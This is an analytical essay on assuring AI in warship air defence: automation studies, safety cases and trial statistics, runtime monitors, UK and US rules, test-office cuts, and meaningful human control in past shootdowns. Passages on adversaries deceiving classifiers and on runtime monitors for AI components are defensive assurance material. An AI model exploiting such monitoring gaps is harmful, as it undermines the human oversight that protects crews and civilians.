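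Adaptive allocation has the software take over tasks when the operator is busy and hand them back when things are quiet. In theory, this keeps people practised and informed. *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control* (Chen, Visser and colleagues, 2017) tested this in simulated submarine tracking. Automation that switched on and off with the workload did not improve performance or ease workload, and it still reduced situation awareness. Letting participants switch it themselves helped moderately, but also reduced their awareness.

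A fixed division of work may be simpler and better if the person keeps the right part. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gave pilots a targeting task along with tracking and monitoring tasks that they always did by hand. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon. In another, the pilot released the weapon and the computer did the rest. Pilots who released the weapon themselves responded faster in the monitoring task. This suggests that a required action can keep a person attentive, but it does not show that pilots would have noticed a wrongly identified target.

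### Team checks and the Intelligent Ship

A watch team can also check itself by talking, because when an operator says a height or a label aloud, someone with different information can object. More integrated consoles reduce the need to talk, since everyone can see the information without asking. Michailovs (2019), in *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*, suggests that this talk probably gives the control room a point of reference, including when information conflicts.

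Britain's Intelligent Ship project offers some evidence on this from experienced officers. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes four trials in a simulated command space at the defence laboratory Dstl. A small group of military advisers played the captain, the warfare officers, the officer of the watch and the engineer. Their software included SYCOIEA, the weapon-assignment aid that the Royal Navy had tried at sea in 2021, and agents for navigation, planning, damage control and predicting the enemy's moves.

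In the final trial, the advisers ran parts of a mission both with the agents exchanging information directly and with them working separately. Networking the agents made the officers feel less rushed and may have reduced their mental workload. But in the planning and transit phases, it appeared to lower their situation awareness, and they became less inclined to trust the software. They generally talked less when the agents were networked.

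These results fit the idea that people lose track of work they have handed over, but they are weak evidence for it. There were only five runs and a handful of officers, who had received little training on the agents. The networked runs came first, so the officers may have understood the later, non-networked runs better because they had more practice by then. Cooke and Tate describe the results only as "indicative".

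In the earlier trials, officers kept asking each other aloud whether the system was doing what they had told it to, because many automatic processes gave little or no confirmation. The contractor built a dashboard to show this, but the laboratory's servers could not run it at the same time as the agents, so the final trial did not test it. On a warship, such a display would need to show when information had failed to get through as well as when a task was complete.

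Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross, on the panel with van Diggelen, said that users should cross-check information rather than rely only on the machine's output, and that they need enough time to do so. As the worked example shows, the benefit of cross-checking depends on where the other information comes from. A navy could assign one member of the watch to look only at evidence the classifier has not used, although this requires a person whom the automation was perhaps meant to replace.

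Training with deliberate faults has some direct experimental support. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not remove it. The sample was small and the study did not simulate a warship, but the remedy requires few resources and addresses a known gap. The Patriot crews of 2003 had not trained for misclassifications that tests had revealed.

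If a simulator gets one label in five wrong and the real system only one in five hundred, crews may learn to reject good advice. But if simulated faults are as rare as real ones, most sailors will never see one in training. Instructors could use frequent faults to teach crews to recognize errors, and tell them the true rate separately. They should also include cases where the machine is right and a confident colleague is wrong, as happened on *Vincennes*.

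### What a ship's officer might ask for

In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (2026), Babick considers these problems from the position of an executive officer, a ship's second in command. He asks whether sailors will trust an AI system enough to use it, "but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves". Crews often work six hours on and six hours off for weeks, so any check that depends on constant alertness will be weakest when they need it.

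At a minimum, he requires the software to run on the ship's own hardware, because satellite links fail, an enemy may jam them, and transmitting can give away the ship's position. He also wants the system to show why it recommends something and how confident it is. The experiments suggest that this information would help sailors accept good advice, but that he should not count on it to help them catch bad advice.

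The uses Babick considers most promising are mostly far from the decision to fire a weapon. They include finding patterns in maintenance records, summarising logs and bringing up the right instructions during a fire or flood. For the first two, the crew usually has time to check the original records, and a mistake is easier to reverse than a missile launch. He still wants any summary to give readers access to its sources.

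Babick also asks whether losing the AI during a major battle would create a weakness the crew had not trained for. A navy could test this by switching the software off without warning in some exercises and comparing the crew's results with those from before it was installed. Few crews will have earlier results to compare unless someone measures their performance before installation.

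## What evidence can justify trusting the system

Comparing crews with and without the software would give a navy part of the evidence it needs before relying on AI in battle. The goal is what engineers call assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Some established methods of assuring weapon software stop working when a component learns its behaviour from data.

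### How engineers assure conventional weapon software

The work starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways a system could hurt people, such as a missile launching when nobody has ordered it, and work back to the faults that could cause each one. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, then eliminate it through design if they can, or reduce the risk with interlocks, warnings and training. American programmes follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E.

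Engineers then turn the safety goals into requirements at several levels. Suppose a ship must never fire on an aircraft that has identified itself as friendly. At the next level, the software must refuse a launch order against any track with a recent valid IFF reply. At the lowest level, a piece of code checks whether the last valid reply came within a set time limit and, if it did, blocks the order. Testers write tests for each requirement, and a reviewer can follow the chain from the safety goal to the code and back.

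People outside the programme also review the evidence. The US Navy set up its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after a fire on the carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 sailors in 1967. Legal reviews of new weapons are a separate check.

These methods do not guarantee good software. For example, the Navy has been correcting faults in Aegis since the *Gettysburg* shootdown. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates one recent Aegis version as not operationally suitable because of low reliability and availability.

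### What changes when a component learns from data

Hazard analysis still works for a learned component because it starts from the harm rather than the code. Tracing requirements usually fails at the lowest level, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936. No single parameter in a trained model corresponds to a requirement, so the ministry requires teams to show that the training method and data together achieve the intent of the higher-level requirement.

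Two other checks are much less useful for learned models. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run, because a fault may hide in a branch that no test has reached. A typical neural network performs the same sequence of calculations for every track, so a single test can run nearly all of its code and reveal almost nothing. Testers also try cases on both sides of each threshold, which is harder with a learned model because they first have to find its decision boundaries.

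The US Navy sponsored a study of these risks at the Naval Postgraduate School. In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) examined AI aids for planning missions and deciding when to fire, including in air and missile defence. They traced the new safety risks to the nature of AI systems, the data behind them and how people work with them, and warned that the causes of failures may be hard to detect, predict or prevent. Because they relied on published research, discussions with experts and analysis of hypothetical scenarios, the study is useful for identifying possible failures but doesn't show how often they would occur.

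Johnson and colleagues also describe AI systems as non-deterministic and adaptive, which overstates the problem for many classifiers. A navy can freeze a classifier after training, and the frozen classifier will normally give the same output for the same input. But its output for a track unlike any in its training data is hard to predict.

The study groups the remedies into inherently safe designs, safety reserves, ways to fail safely and procedural safeguards. An inherently safe design for missile-warning software could leave it unconnected to the launcher. As a safety reserve, the navy could require the software to work with noisier radar data than it expects in service. If the software failed, the ship could return to its older identification rules. A standing procedure could also require an officer to check a track's speed and height before firing.

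### A safety case for a missile classifier

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides such a case into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The argument is easy to neglect. Thousands of successful tests off a friendly coast support a claim about a battle only if someone can explain why the test conditions are similar enough to those of the battle.

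The table outlines a case for a hypothetical classifier that examines each air track and shows the air warfare officer a flag if it classifies the track as an anti-ship missile. The classifier cannot fire a weapon or change the track's identity label.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 aircraft as missiles and misses fewer than 1 in 20 missiles |
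| Operating conditions | One radar model and software version, tracks at least four seconds old, listed missile types, jamming below a set level |
| Hazards | The crew fires on an aircraft after a false flag; the crew reacts late to a missile that has no flag; a flag appears on the wrong track; the classifier stops working and nobody notices |
| Evidence | Recorded air traffic, live targets, simulated attacks, an audit of the training data, trials with crews, records from service |
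| Remaining doubt | New missile types, deliberate deception, friendly aircraft that behave unusually during a battle |

The two error rates in the claim also need justification. A ship that tracks 200 aircraft a day on a 180-day deployment tracks 36,000 in all, so a false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce three or four false flags. Of the two checkers compared earlier, the one with independent evidence would accept fewer than one of these on average, and the one who sees only the same display would accept about three. The same classifier could therefore be acceptable on one ship and too dangerous on another.

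### How many trials the claim needs

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If failures occur, the test has to be longer.

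| Failures observed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance, because stopping when the result looks good produces a bound on the failure rate that is too low. If developers retrain the classifier after a failure, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

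The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. An airliner that flies the same route every morning produces nearly the same track each time, so testers learn little more from a hundred of its flights than from a few. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. If 30,000 tracks come from 300 routes with 100 flights each and ρ is 0.1, they count as only about 2,750 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 1 in 900.

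The trials must also be representative. Suppose the 30,000 tracks include only 60 fighters with broken transponders returning to a carrier. Even if the classifier gets all 60 right, its error rate for such fighters could be as high as 5%, and these are the aircraft a crew is most likely to shoot down by mistake. The safety case should therefore give a separate error rate for each group of aircraft that matters.

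### Live firings, recordings and simulation

If a navy launched one target missile every day, 30,000 trials would take 82 years. Real tests are much slower. DOT&E reports that the US Navy needed nine attempts between November 2023 and April 2025 to complete two test drops of a guided bomb against moving targets at sea. Bad weather, encryption keys that did not load correctly, incompatible data links and faulty equipment stopped the other attempts.

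Testers can check for false flags using recorded aircraft tracks, without a missile. A ship that records 200 aircraft a day collects 30,000 tracks in 150 days, and a computer can run the classifier on all of them. Someone has to establish what each track was, which is usually possible afterwards from flight records.

The safety case makes a much weaker claim about missed missiles because they are harder to test for. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 20 takes about 60 missile tracks without a miss. A navy might gather that many over several years of exercises, but most would come from target drones that only partly imitate the enemy's missiles.

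Simulation can provide some of the evidence that live testing can't. Testers can send hundreds of missiles at a simulated ship, change one condition at a time and look for combinations that make the classifier fail. DOT&E calls live operational testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and supports simulation, provided testers keep checking the simulators against physical tests.

If a classifier correctly identifies a million simulated attacks without a failure, this shows that its failure rate in the simulator is below 3 in a million. But if 1 real missile in 200 behaves in a way the simulator cannot reproduce, the classifier might miss all of those, and its real failure rate could be 1 in 200 however many simulations the testers run. Only real data can show how large the gap is between simulated and real performance. Because a model may also learn quirks of the simulator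 that no person would notice, the UK Ministry of Defence advises teams to validate synthetic data from the point of view of the AI.

Building a simulator that testers can trust takes years. The US Navy is developing a test bed that simulates the Aegis combat system, and DOT&E reports that the Navy expects to accredit it for Baseline 10 in fiscal year 2028, about five years after the first destroyer with that software arrived. In March 2025, live tracking exercises with the cruiser *Chosin* and the destroyer *Mustin*, which run older software, revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network that shares radar data between ships, but mechanical and electrical trouble on *Chosin* cut the test period short.

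### Data, unfamiliar tracks and deception

An audit of the training data can find problems that no number of successful trials would reveal. The UK Ministry of Defence asks whether the data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For the missile classifier, an auditor would check that the recordings come from the same type of radar as the ship's, that the tracks are labelled correctly and that rare missiles appear often enough.

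The ministry also requires separate data for training the model, for testing it during development and for a final check by an independent team. If developers split one collection at random, pieces of the same flight may end up in all three sets. The model can then score well by recognising flights from its training data. Keeping each flight in one set helps, but collecting the final set on another ship or in another region is better.

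Teams must also show that the system behaves safely outside its approved operating conditions. One way to do this is to leave a whole missile type out of the training data and then test the classifier on it. If the classifier confidently labels it an ordinary aircraft, it may well do the same with a type that the navy has never recorded. Marking the track as unfamiliar and leaving the decision to the crew would be much safer. Testers should repeat this with several types, since some missiles resemble each other more than others.

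The 3/n rule assumes that cases are drawn at random from ordinary conditions, but an enemy trying to deceive the classifier looks for cases in which it fails and repeats them. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 offers little assurance if the enemy can produce the failing case at will. The best available evidence comes from a skilled team that tries to deceive the classifier and reports how much knowledge and effort it needed. If the team fails, this shows only that those people could not deceive the classifier in the time they had.

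Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warn that an opponent can download a public model and study its weaknesses, which may remain after a developer adapts the model for military use. They recommend using several different models for the same task. This would also help a fleet, since a trick that works on one ship would otherwise work on all of them.

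### Monitors, fallback modes and logs

Some of the evidence can only come from the system in service. A runtime monitor is a separate program, usually built from ordinary rules, that checks the classifier while the classifier runs. For example, it can warn the crew when jamming exceeds the approved level, or withhold a flag from a track moving too slowly to be any known missile.

A monitor can also compare the classifier's record with the claim in its safety case. At 200 aircraft a day, a claimed false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000 means an average of one false flag every 50 days. If the claim is true, the chance of three or more false flags in five days is only about 1 in 6,500, so a crew that sees three in that time has good reason to switch the classifier off and report it. Misses are harder to monitor because a ship meets few missiles. A monitor adds little if it relies on the same faulty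 data as the classifier.

The ship then needs a fallback mode, because a missile warning may not be safe to turn off during an attack the way a machine tool usually is. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes systems that "fail safe" from those that "fail operational", which keep working in some form. The missile classifier could hand over to the older rule-based identification, with a clear sign on the display that it has done so. Without that sign, the crew could not tell whether a missing flag meant that the classifier had found no missile or had stopped working. Crews also have to practise with the older rules for the fallback to be usable.

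Feldman and colleagues want weapon systems to record the inputs behind every recommendation, much as the Aegis tapes on *Vincennes* recorded the ship's measurements. A log for an AI component should also include the software version, what the display showed at each moment and what the operator did next. Engineers can use this record to find the cause of an error and build new tests. Someone also has to read the logs and act on them while the ship is still at sea, which did not happen on *Gettysburg*.

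### Testing the crew with the classifier

A good classifier does not guarantee good decisions, as the ship-hunting experiment showed. Testers therefore need to give crews realistic scenarios with and without the classifier, including some where it is wrong, and count the wrongful shots and missed missiles.

Testing the parts separately can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose a navy wants to show that false flags will lead to fewer than one wrongful shot in a million aircraft tracks. Testing the classifier and crew together would take about 3 million tracks. Instead, testers could use 30,000 tracks to show that the classifier falsely flags fewer than 1 in 10,000, and 300 crew decisions to show that crews fire on fewer than 1 in 100 of the aircraft it falsely flags. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in a million, with at least 90% confidence that both hold.

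This works only if the 300 false flags are like the ones the classifier really produces. If testers put flags on slow airliners, any competent crew will reject them. The classifier is more likely to falsely flag a fast, low aircraft with no IFF reply, and the crew may make the same mistake for the same reasons. The decisions should also come from many crews, because thirty decisions by one watch team are not independent trials. The calculation also leaves out aircraft that a crew shoots down without any flag, as happened on *Vincennes*.

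The UK Ministry of Defence requires programmes to involve users in testing, including after an AI component is retrained, but its human factors policy and the matching defence standard do not specifically address AI. DOT&E wants testers to measure workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do so. A survey can show that a crew found a classifier tiring to use, but not whether the crew would have noticed when the classifier flagged something wrongly.

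Johnson and colleagues suggest that the level of automation should depend on the situation, with more human involvement when there is time and more automatic engagement when there is not. A navy that follows this advice has to test every mode. It also has to test switching between modes, which can be as confusing as Patriot's standby arrangement was in 2003.

### Approving each update

The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both new and old behaviour after each update, to check whether retraining has made the system worse at anything it did before. Rerunning 30,000 recorded tracks takes a computer little time, so a navy has no good reason to skip this check, even for an update installed at sea.

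A test set provides weaker evidence the more often developers reuse it. A model whose failure rate is exactly 3/n has about a 5% chance of passing n trials without a failure. If developers try 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, even though none has a failure rate below 3/n. The independent testers should therefore keep some recordings that developers never see, and replace them regularly.

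Assistants built on language models can change even when nobody installs an update. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that remembers earlier sessions is no longer quite the system that testers examined. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, including that a system behaves repeatably and that old evidence stays valid. The properties of agents weaken all eight. Their review did not cover conventional classifiers, so this finding applies more to software such as the Pentagon's Agent Network than to a frozen missile classifier.

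Richard and colleagues still think testers can support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission or that software blocks certain actions while it runs. They recommend stating what would make the evidence expire and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This seems sensible for classifiers too. A navy could require a new approval after a radar upgrade, a move to another region or the appearance of a new missile. The review does not assess how to show that people can supervise an agent effectively, which would matter a great deal in an operations room.

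### British and American rules

Britain has written rules specifically for military AI, while the main American safety standard covers hazards of every kind.

| | JSP 936, Part 1 | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.1, November 2024 | Revision E, first issued in May 2012, current issue dated 27 September 2023 |
| Scope | AI in any British defence project | Hazards from hardware and software throughout a system's life |
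| Treatment of learned software | Rules for data, retraining, monitoring and use outside approved conditions | A general method for software, according to its control over a hazard |
| Who decides on the most serious risks | The ministry's second most senior official, or ministers in exceptional cases | Officials named in a separate Pentagon instruction |

AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* gives the date of the current American issue. The British directive, JSP 936, supplements existing safety rules. Where appropriate, programmes must also comply with Defence Standard 00-056 on system safety and 00-055 on software and other programmable parts. The directive cites the 2023 edition of the first and the 2021 edition of the second. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026.

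Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers place software in one of five categories, from autonomous control of a hazard to no effect on safety. Software that informs an operator's decision generally needs less analysis than software that controls a weapon. The category should reflect how much checking a crew can do, which crew trials could measure. An engineer might put the missile classifier in a category that needs less analysis because a person decides whether to fire, but if the officer has 13 seconds and no other information, the classifier's flag largely determines the decision.

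If officials require the American standard in a contract without naming specific tasks, only two of its sections are mandatory, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › System Safety*.

The British rules are more demanding on paper. The ministry states that AI must not be adopted where problems in assuring it create too much risk, but it also calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that contracts do not yet include concrete terms for the duties to monitor AI and renew its assurance. A supplier could therefore deliver a classifier that passes its tests and have no obligation to keep checking it. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Cockburn and Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including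 the adequacy of the evidence and arguments.

JSP 936 also allows a team to argue that AI is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. This is a fair test in principle, because demanding perfection could keep a worse system in service. But the comparison requires measurements of how often crews make the same mistakes without the AI, and few navies have published such figures.

### AI-written code

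AI also writes software for weapons, which creates a different problem from AI that runs inside them. A program written by a language model may consist of ordinary rules that an engineer can read, trace to requirements and test, but the model can write code faster than people can review it.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any change that AI makes to functions critical to safety or security. The code must also go through the same reviews and security tests as handwritten code, or similar ones, and programmes must record which models and important datasets they used. Under the instruction, developers remain fully accountable for the result (see also Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

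These rules are sound, but a reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct changes may read the next one less carefully, just as an operator may stop checking a classifier's output closely after it has been right many times. Programmes could measure this by planting known faults in the code and counting how many the reviewers find.

The instruction also covers software that contains AI. Programmes must set performance benchmarks for each AI capability, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. The instruction does not specify error rates or numbers of trials, so a programme could comply by setting benchmarks that are far too easy.

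### Fewer people to check the evidence

The Pentagon has cut the staff of DOT&E, the office that independently judges whether its weapons work. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the reduction in May 2025, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Some of the civilian posts have since been restored, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

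| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts for naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |

The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching the forces with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

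DOT&E's oversight list in February 2026 also included only 15 of the Pentagon's about 110 fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cuts do not mean that testing has stopped. But a service that wants a new system has an interest in a good result, while an independent office can insist on a harder test or report a failure to Congress. In August, members of Congress called the reorganisation "costly and reckless" in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

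### The case for fielding faster

Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of good weapons to the forces. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) makes a more careful case for speed. It attributes the slow adoption of AI partly to uncertainty about what testing and assurance require, and argues that clear, consistent requirements would help programmes move faster.

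Delaying a new system can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new classifier would reduce the share of missiles missed from 10% to 5%, and a group of ships faces 40 missiles during six more months of testing. With the old software, the ships would miss two missiles that the new classifier would probably have caught. The delay does more harm if the enemy changes tactics every few weeks. The old software also never had to meet the standard that critics now demand of its replacement.

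The weakness in this argument is that the 5% figure itself needs evidence. If the update instead raises the miss rate to 15%, installing it results in the same two extra missed missiles, and without good tests nobody knows whether the ships have received the better update or the worse one. The former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accept that cutting the office could speed up fielding, but warn of losing independent oversight.

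Some of the evidence can be collected quickly without putting anyone at risk. An article in War on the Rocks proposes equipping ships and aircraft with isolated software environments that can read live data but not change anything. A navy could run a new classifier this way on 20 ships without showing the crews which tracks it flags. If each ship tracked 200 aircraft a day, the navy would collect 30,000 tracks in about eight days, although many would not be independent. The Pentagon's new software instruction already directs operational testers to accept data from systems in use if it is realistic enough.

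GAO has recommended involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds, using digital replicas of weapons and regular input from users. These methods could shorten the time between updates more safely than removing independent testers would. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations.

Running a classifier with its flags hidden from the crew cannot show how the crew will respond to them, and ordinary traffic contains too few missiles to show how well the classifier identifies them. A navy could reasonably install a new map display or maintenance aid before finishing crew trials, but if a classifier may persuade an officer to fire, the navy should finish the trials before the flags appear on the display. If a war makes that impossible, the captain should at least know which trials have not been done.

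## What meaningful human control would require in the operations room

Meaningful human control is the standard that people should have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to answer for it. Good test results can show that a crew and its software rarely make mistakes, but they do not show that anyone is in a position to answer for a particular shot. Most people who debate autonomous weapons accept some version of the standard but disagree about what it requires.

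### An open phrase

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. As Bode and Watts recount, the group's minimum claim was that a machine should not apply force without any human control. Papers for the group also argued that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control.

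Article 36 left the term "meaningful human control" open so that governments could negotiate its content. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, say this "constructive ambiguity" partly explains the term's success in treaty talks. The ambiguity is less helpful to an engineer designing a console, who needs to know what the operator must be able to see and do.

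### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more precise account in 2018. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they can call their own. Applied to a weapon, this gives two conditions:

- Tracking: the people and machines together respond to the moral reasons of those who design and use the weapon, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
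- Tracing: an investigator can trace the outcome to at least one person, among the designers or users, who can understand what the system does and why others may hold them responsible for it.

Tracking depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. If a crew that wants to spare airliners shoots down a missile, tracking requires that the ship would have held fire had the target been an airliner. Neither condition specifies who presses the button, so an automatic weapon could satisfy both and a manual one could fail both. But no ship responds correctly to every relevant fact, and the account sets no threshold for how reliable it must be.

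### Control that varies with the weapon and the setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini think people must keep three jobs: catching mistakes that would harm civilians, bearing criminal responsibility if a weapon breaks the law, and making the decisions about life and death. They think no single level of control suits every weapon, and that the level should depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Learned decision-making, for example, is a reason for more control because it makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

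By default, they want a person to select each target or choose among targets that a program suggests. They would allow weaker control only where states have agreed on an exception. One possible exception is a purely defensive weapon that fires only at objects such as incoming shells and missiles. A program could select the weapon's targets while a person supervises and can veto its choices. Phalanx, used as intended, is one of their examples. They might also let a program select targets with people inside, subject to a person's approval, in places without civilians, such as the high seas.

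On a warship, both exceptions depend on correct identification. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 thought it was firing at a missile, and so did the crew of *Gettysburg* in 2024. A rule that relaxes control for shots at missiles would therefore have relaxed it in both cases. Airliners cross the high seas, so civilians may be present there too. A safer exception would cover only tracks whose measured speed and height rule out a crewed aircraft, such as one moving at 850 metres a second, 5 metres above the water.

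### Timely choices across a system's life

Boardman and Butcher, in work for NATO, define control as the ability to make "timely, informed choices" that influence AI-based systems and enable the best possible operational outcomes. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, set out the six dimensions that came from this work:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
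- the ability to change what the system does
- time to decide and intervene
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict the system's behaviour and its effects

Each is a matter of degree. A later NATO research group reworded the definition so that people must also be able to prevent an undesired effect, now or in the future. The change improves the definition for air defence, where the most important choice is often not to fire.

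The group spent four years working on how to achieve such control in practice. It concluded that much of the work happens before anyone enters the operations room, starting with law and policy and moving through design, testing, training and mission planning. The work then continues through the mission and the debrief. For a CMS, a designer might make the display show IFF faults, a tester would check that the warning appears, and an instructor would teach crews how to respond. After each watch, someone would have to report the faults, which did not happen on *Gettysburg*.

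The group's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, identifies 17 possible methods of ensuring control. According to Nordic Defence Sector, they range from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and training for whole organisations, and the group stresses that no single solution suits every system. GovConExec reports that a "bowtie" diagram shows how methods at different levels, from the operator and machine to organisations and societies, affect each other.

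The weakness of this account is that if hundreds of people each influence a small part of the system, perhaps none of them has enough control to answer for a shot. Boardman and McNeish also warn that people can lose control when systems are connected, even if they control each system separately. For example, two captains may each approve their own ship's shots while both rely on the same unchecked label from a data link.

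The group also drafted requirements that a navy could put in a contract. For example, a system must provide "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and act. The brackets mark where each project needs a measurable criterion, which the navy still has to choose and defend.

### Six questions for a CMS

Together, these accounts suggest six questions about an engagement, most of which a navy can also test in a simulator.

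1. Did the person understand the situation? An instructor can freeze an exercise, blank the screens and ask where the friendly aircraft are.
2. Did the person understand the system, including its current faults? Operators can predict what it will do with ten tracks and then compare their answers with what it does.
3. Was there enough time? The count should start when the necessary information appears on the display, which may be well after the radar first detects the target.
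4. Was there independent evidence? A second display does not count if it shows the same classifier's output.
5. Could the person refuse, and stop the weapon once it had started? This takes authority as well as a switch. An officer who expects punishment for any missile that gets through, but none for a wrongful shot, is not entirely free to refuse.
6. Can an investigator trace responsibility to people who had the knowledge and power to act differently? Someone who takes the blame without having either is sometimes called a "moral crumple zone".

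Bode and Watts say that operators need sources beyond the system's own output to check its recommendations, and the earlier calculation about second checks supports this. The six NATO dimensions do not list such independent evidence as a separate item.

These questions concern the conditions in which a crew decides, and a good outcome does not show that those conditions were adequate. If the aircraft that *Gettysburg* shot down had been a Houthi missile, the decision to fire would have been correct, but the crew would have understood its equipment just as poorly.

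### Two engagements

In the *Gettysburg* shootdown, people decided to fire on the basis of a faulty picture. A hypothetical destroyer, by comparison, uses the doctrine statement described earlier, which covers fast, low tracks within 25 kilometres that give no IFF reply. The captain approved the statement before the deployment. The crew has tested it against local traffic, checked the IFF equipment that morning and turned the firing key on because an attack has begun. A missile then approaches at 850 metres a second, and the ship fires at it without further approval.

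| Question | *Gettysburg* | Imaginary destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the situation? | No, people on board believed all friendly aircraft had landed | Mostly, the crew knew the local traffic and the positions of friendly aircraft |
| Understood the system? | No, the new watch did not know about the IFF faults | Mostly, though it may not have foreseen how several statements interact |
| Enough time? | About a minute from detection to announcing the engagement | Months to write the rule, but only 13 seconds to check this track |
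| Independent evidence? | Yes, but the team did not use it effectively | Little, because most of the conditions rely on the same radar |
| Could refuse and stop? | Yes, before launch, though calls to cease fire had little effect | Yes, with the firing key or by aborting the missile, if someone notices in time |
| Responsibility traceable? | Partly, to the captain, but also to those who did not report the faults | Yes, to the captain who approved and activated the statement |

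The destroyer does better on most of the questions, although nobody on board approved that particular shot. It also comes closer to meeting the tracking condition, because its doctrine statement would not have covered the jet that *Gettysburg* shot down.

Automatic fire can also do badly on these questions, as the Patriot launch at the Hornet in 2003 showed. The imaginary destroyer does better because the people who set its rules knew the area, the equipment and the likely targets. If the crew had skipped the IFF check or the test against local traffic, their answers to the first two questions would be much weaker, even though the ship would have fired at the same missile in the same way.

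### Has long practice emptied control of meaning?

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has already made human control "meaningless" in some situations. They mean both that the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate properly, and that operators' control has come to mean less over the decades as machines have taken over more tasks. The operator's remaining role is minimal but "impossibly complex". The operator does little most of the time, and then has seconds to spot an error in a process they may not understand.

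The argument rests on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, used by at least 60 states, and on five shootdowns. Eleven of the systems are short-range, eleven defend a wider area and six are designed against ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts recorded each system's response time and the number of targets it could handle at once, where they could find figures, as rough measures of how much is left to people. Several of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. The Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

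One of the shootdowns shows that a manual mode may do little to guarantee human control. In January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 battery destroyed Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. By Iran's account, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach superiors for authorisation and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think this account suggests the system was in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to match the system's automatic criteria. If so, the operator misidentified the aircraft and had almost no means of correcting the error.

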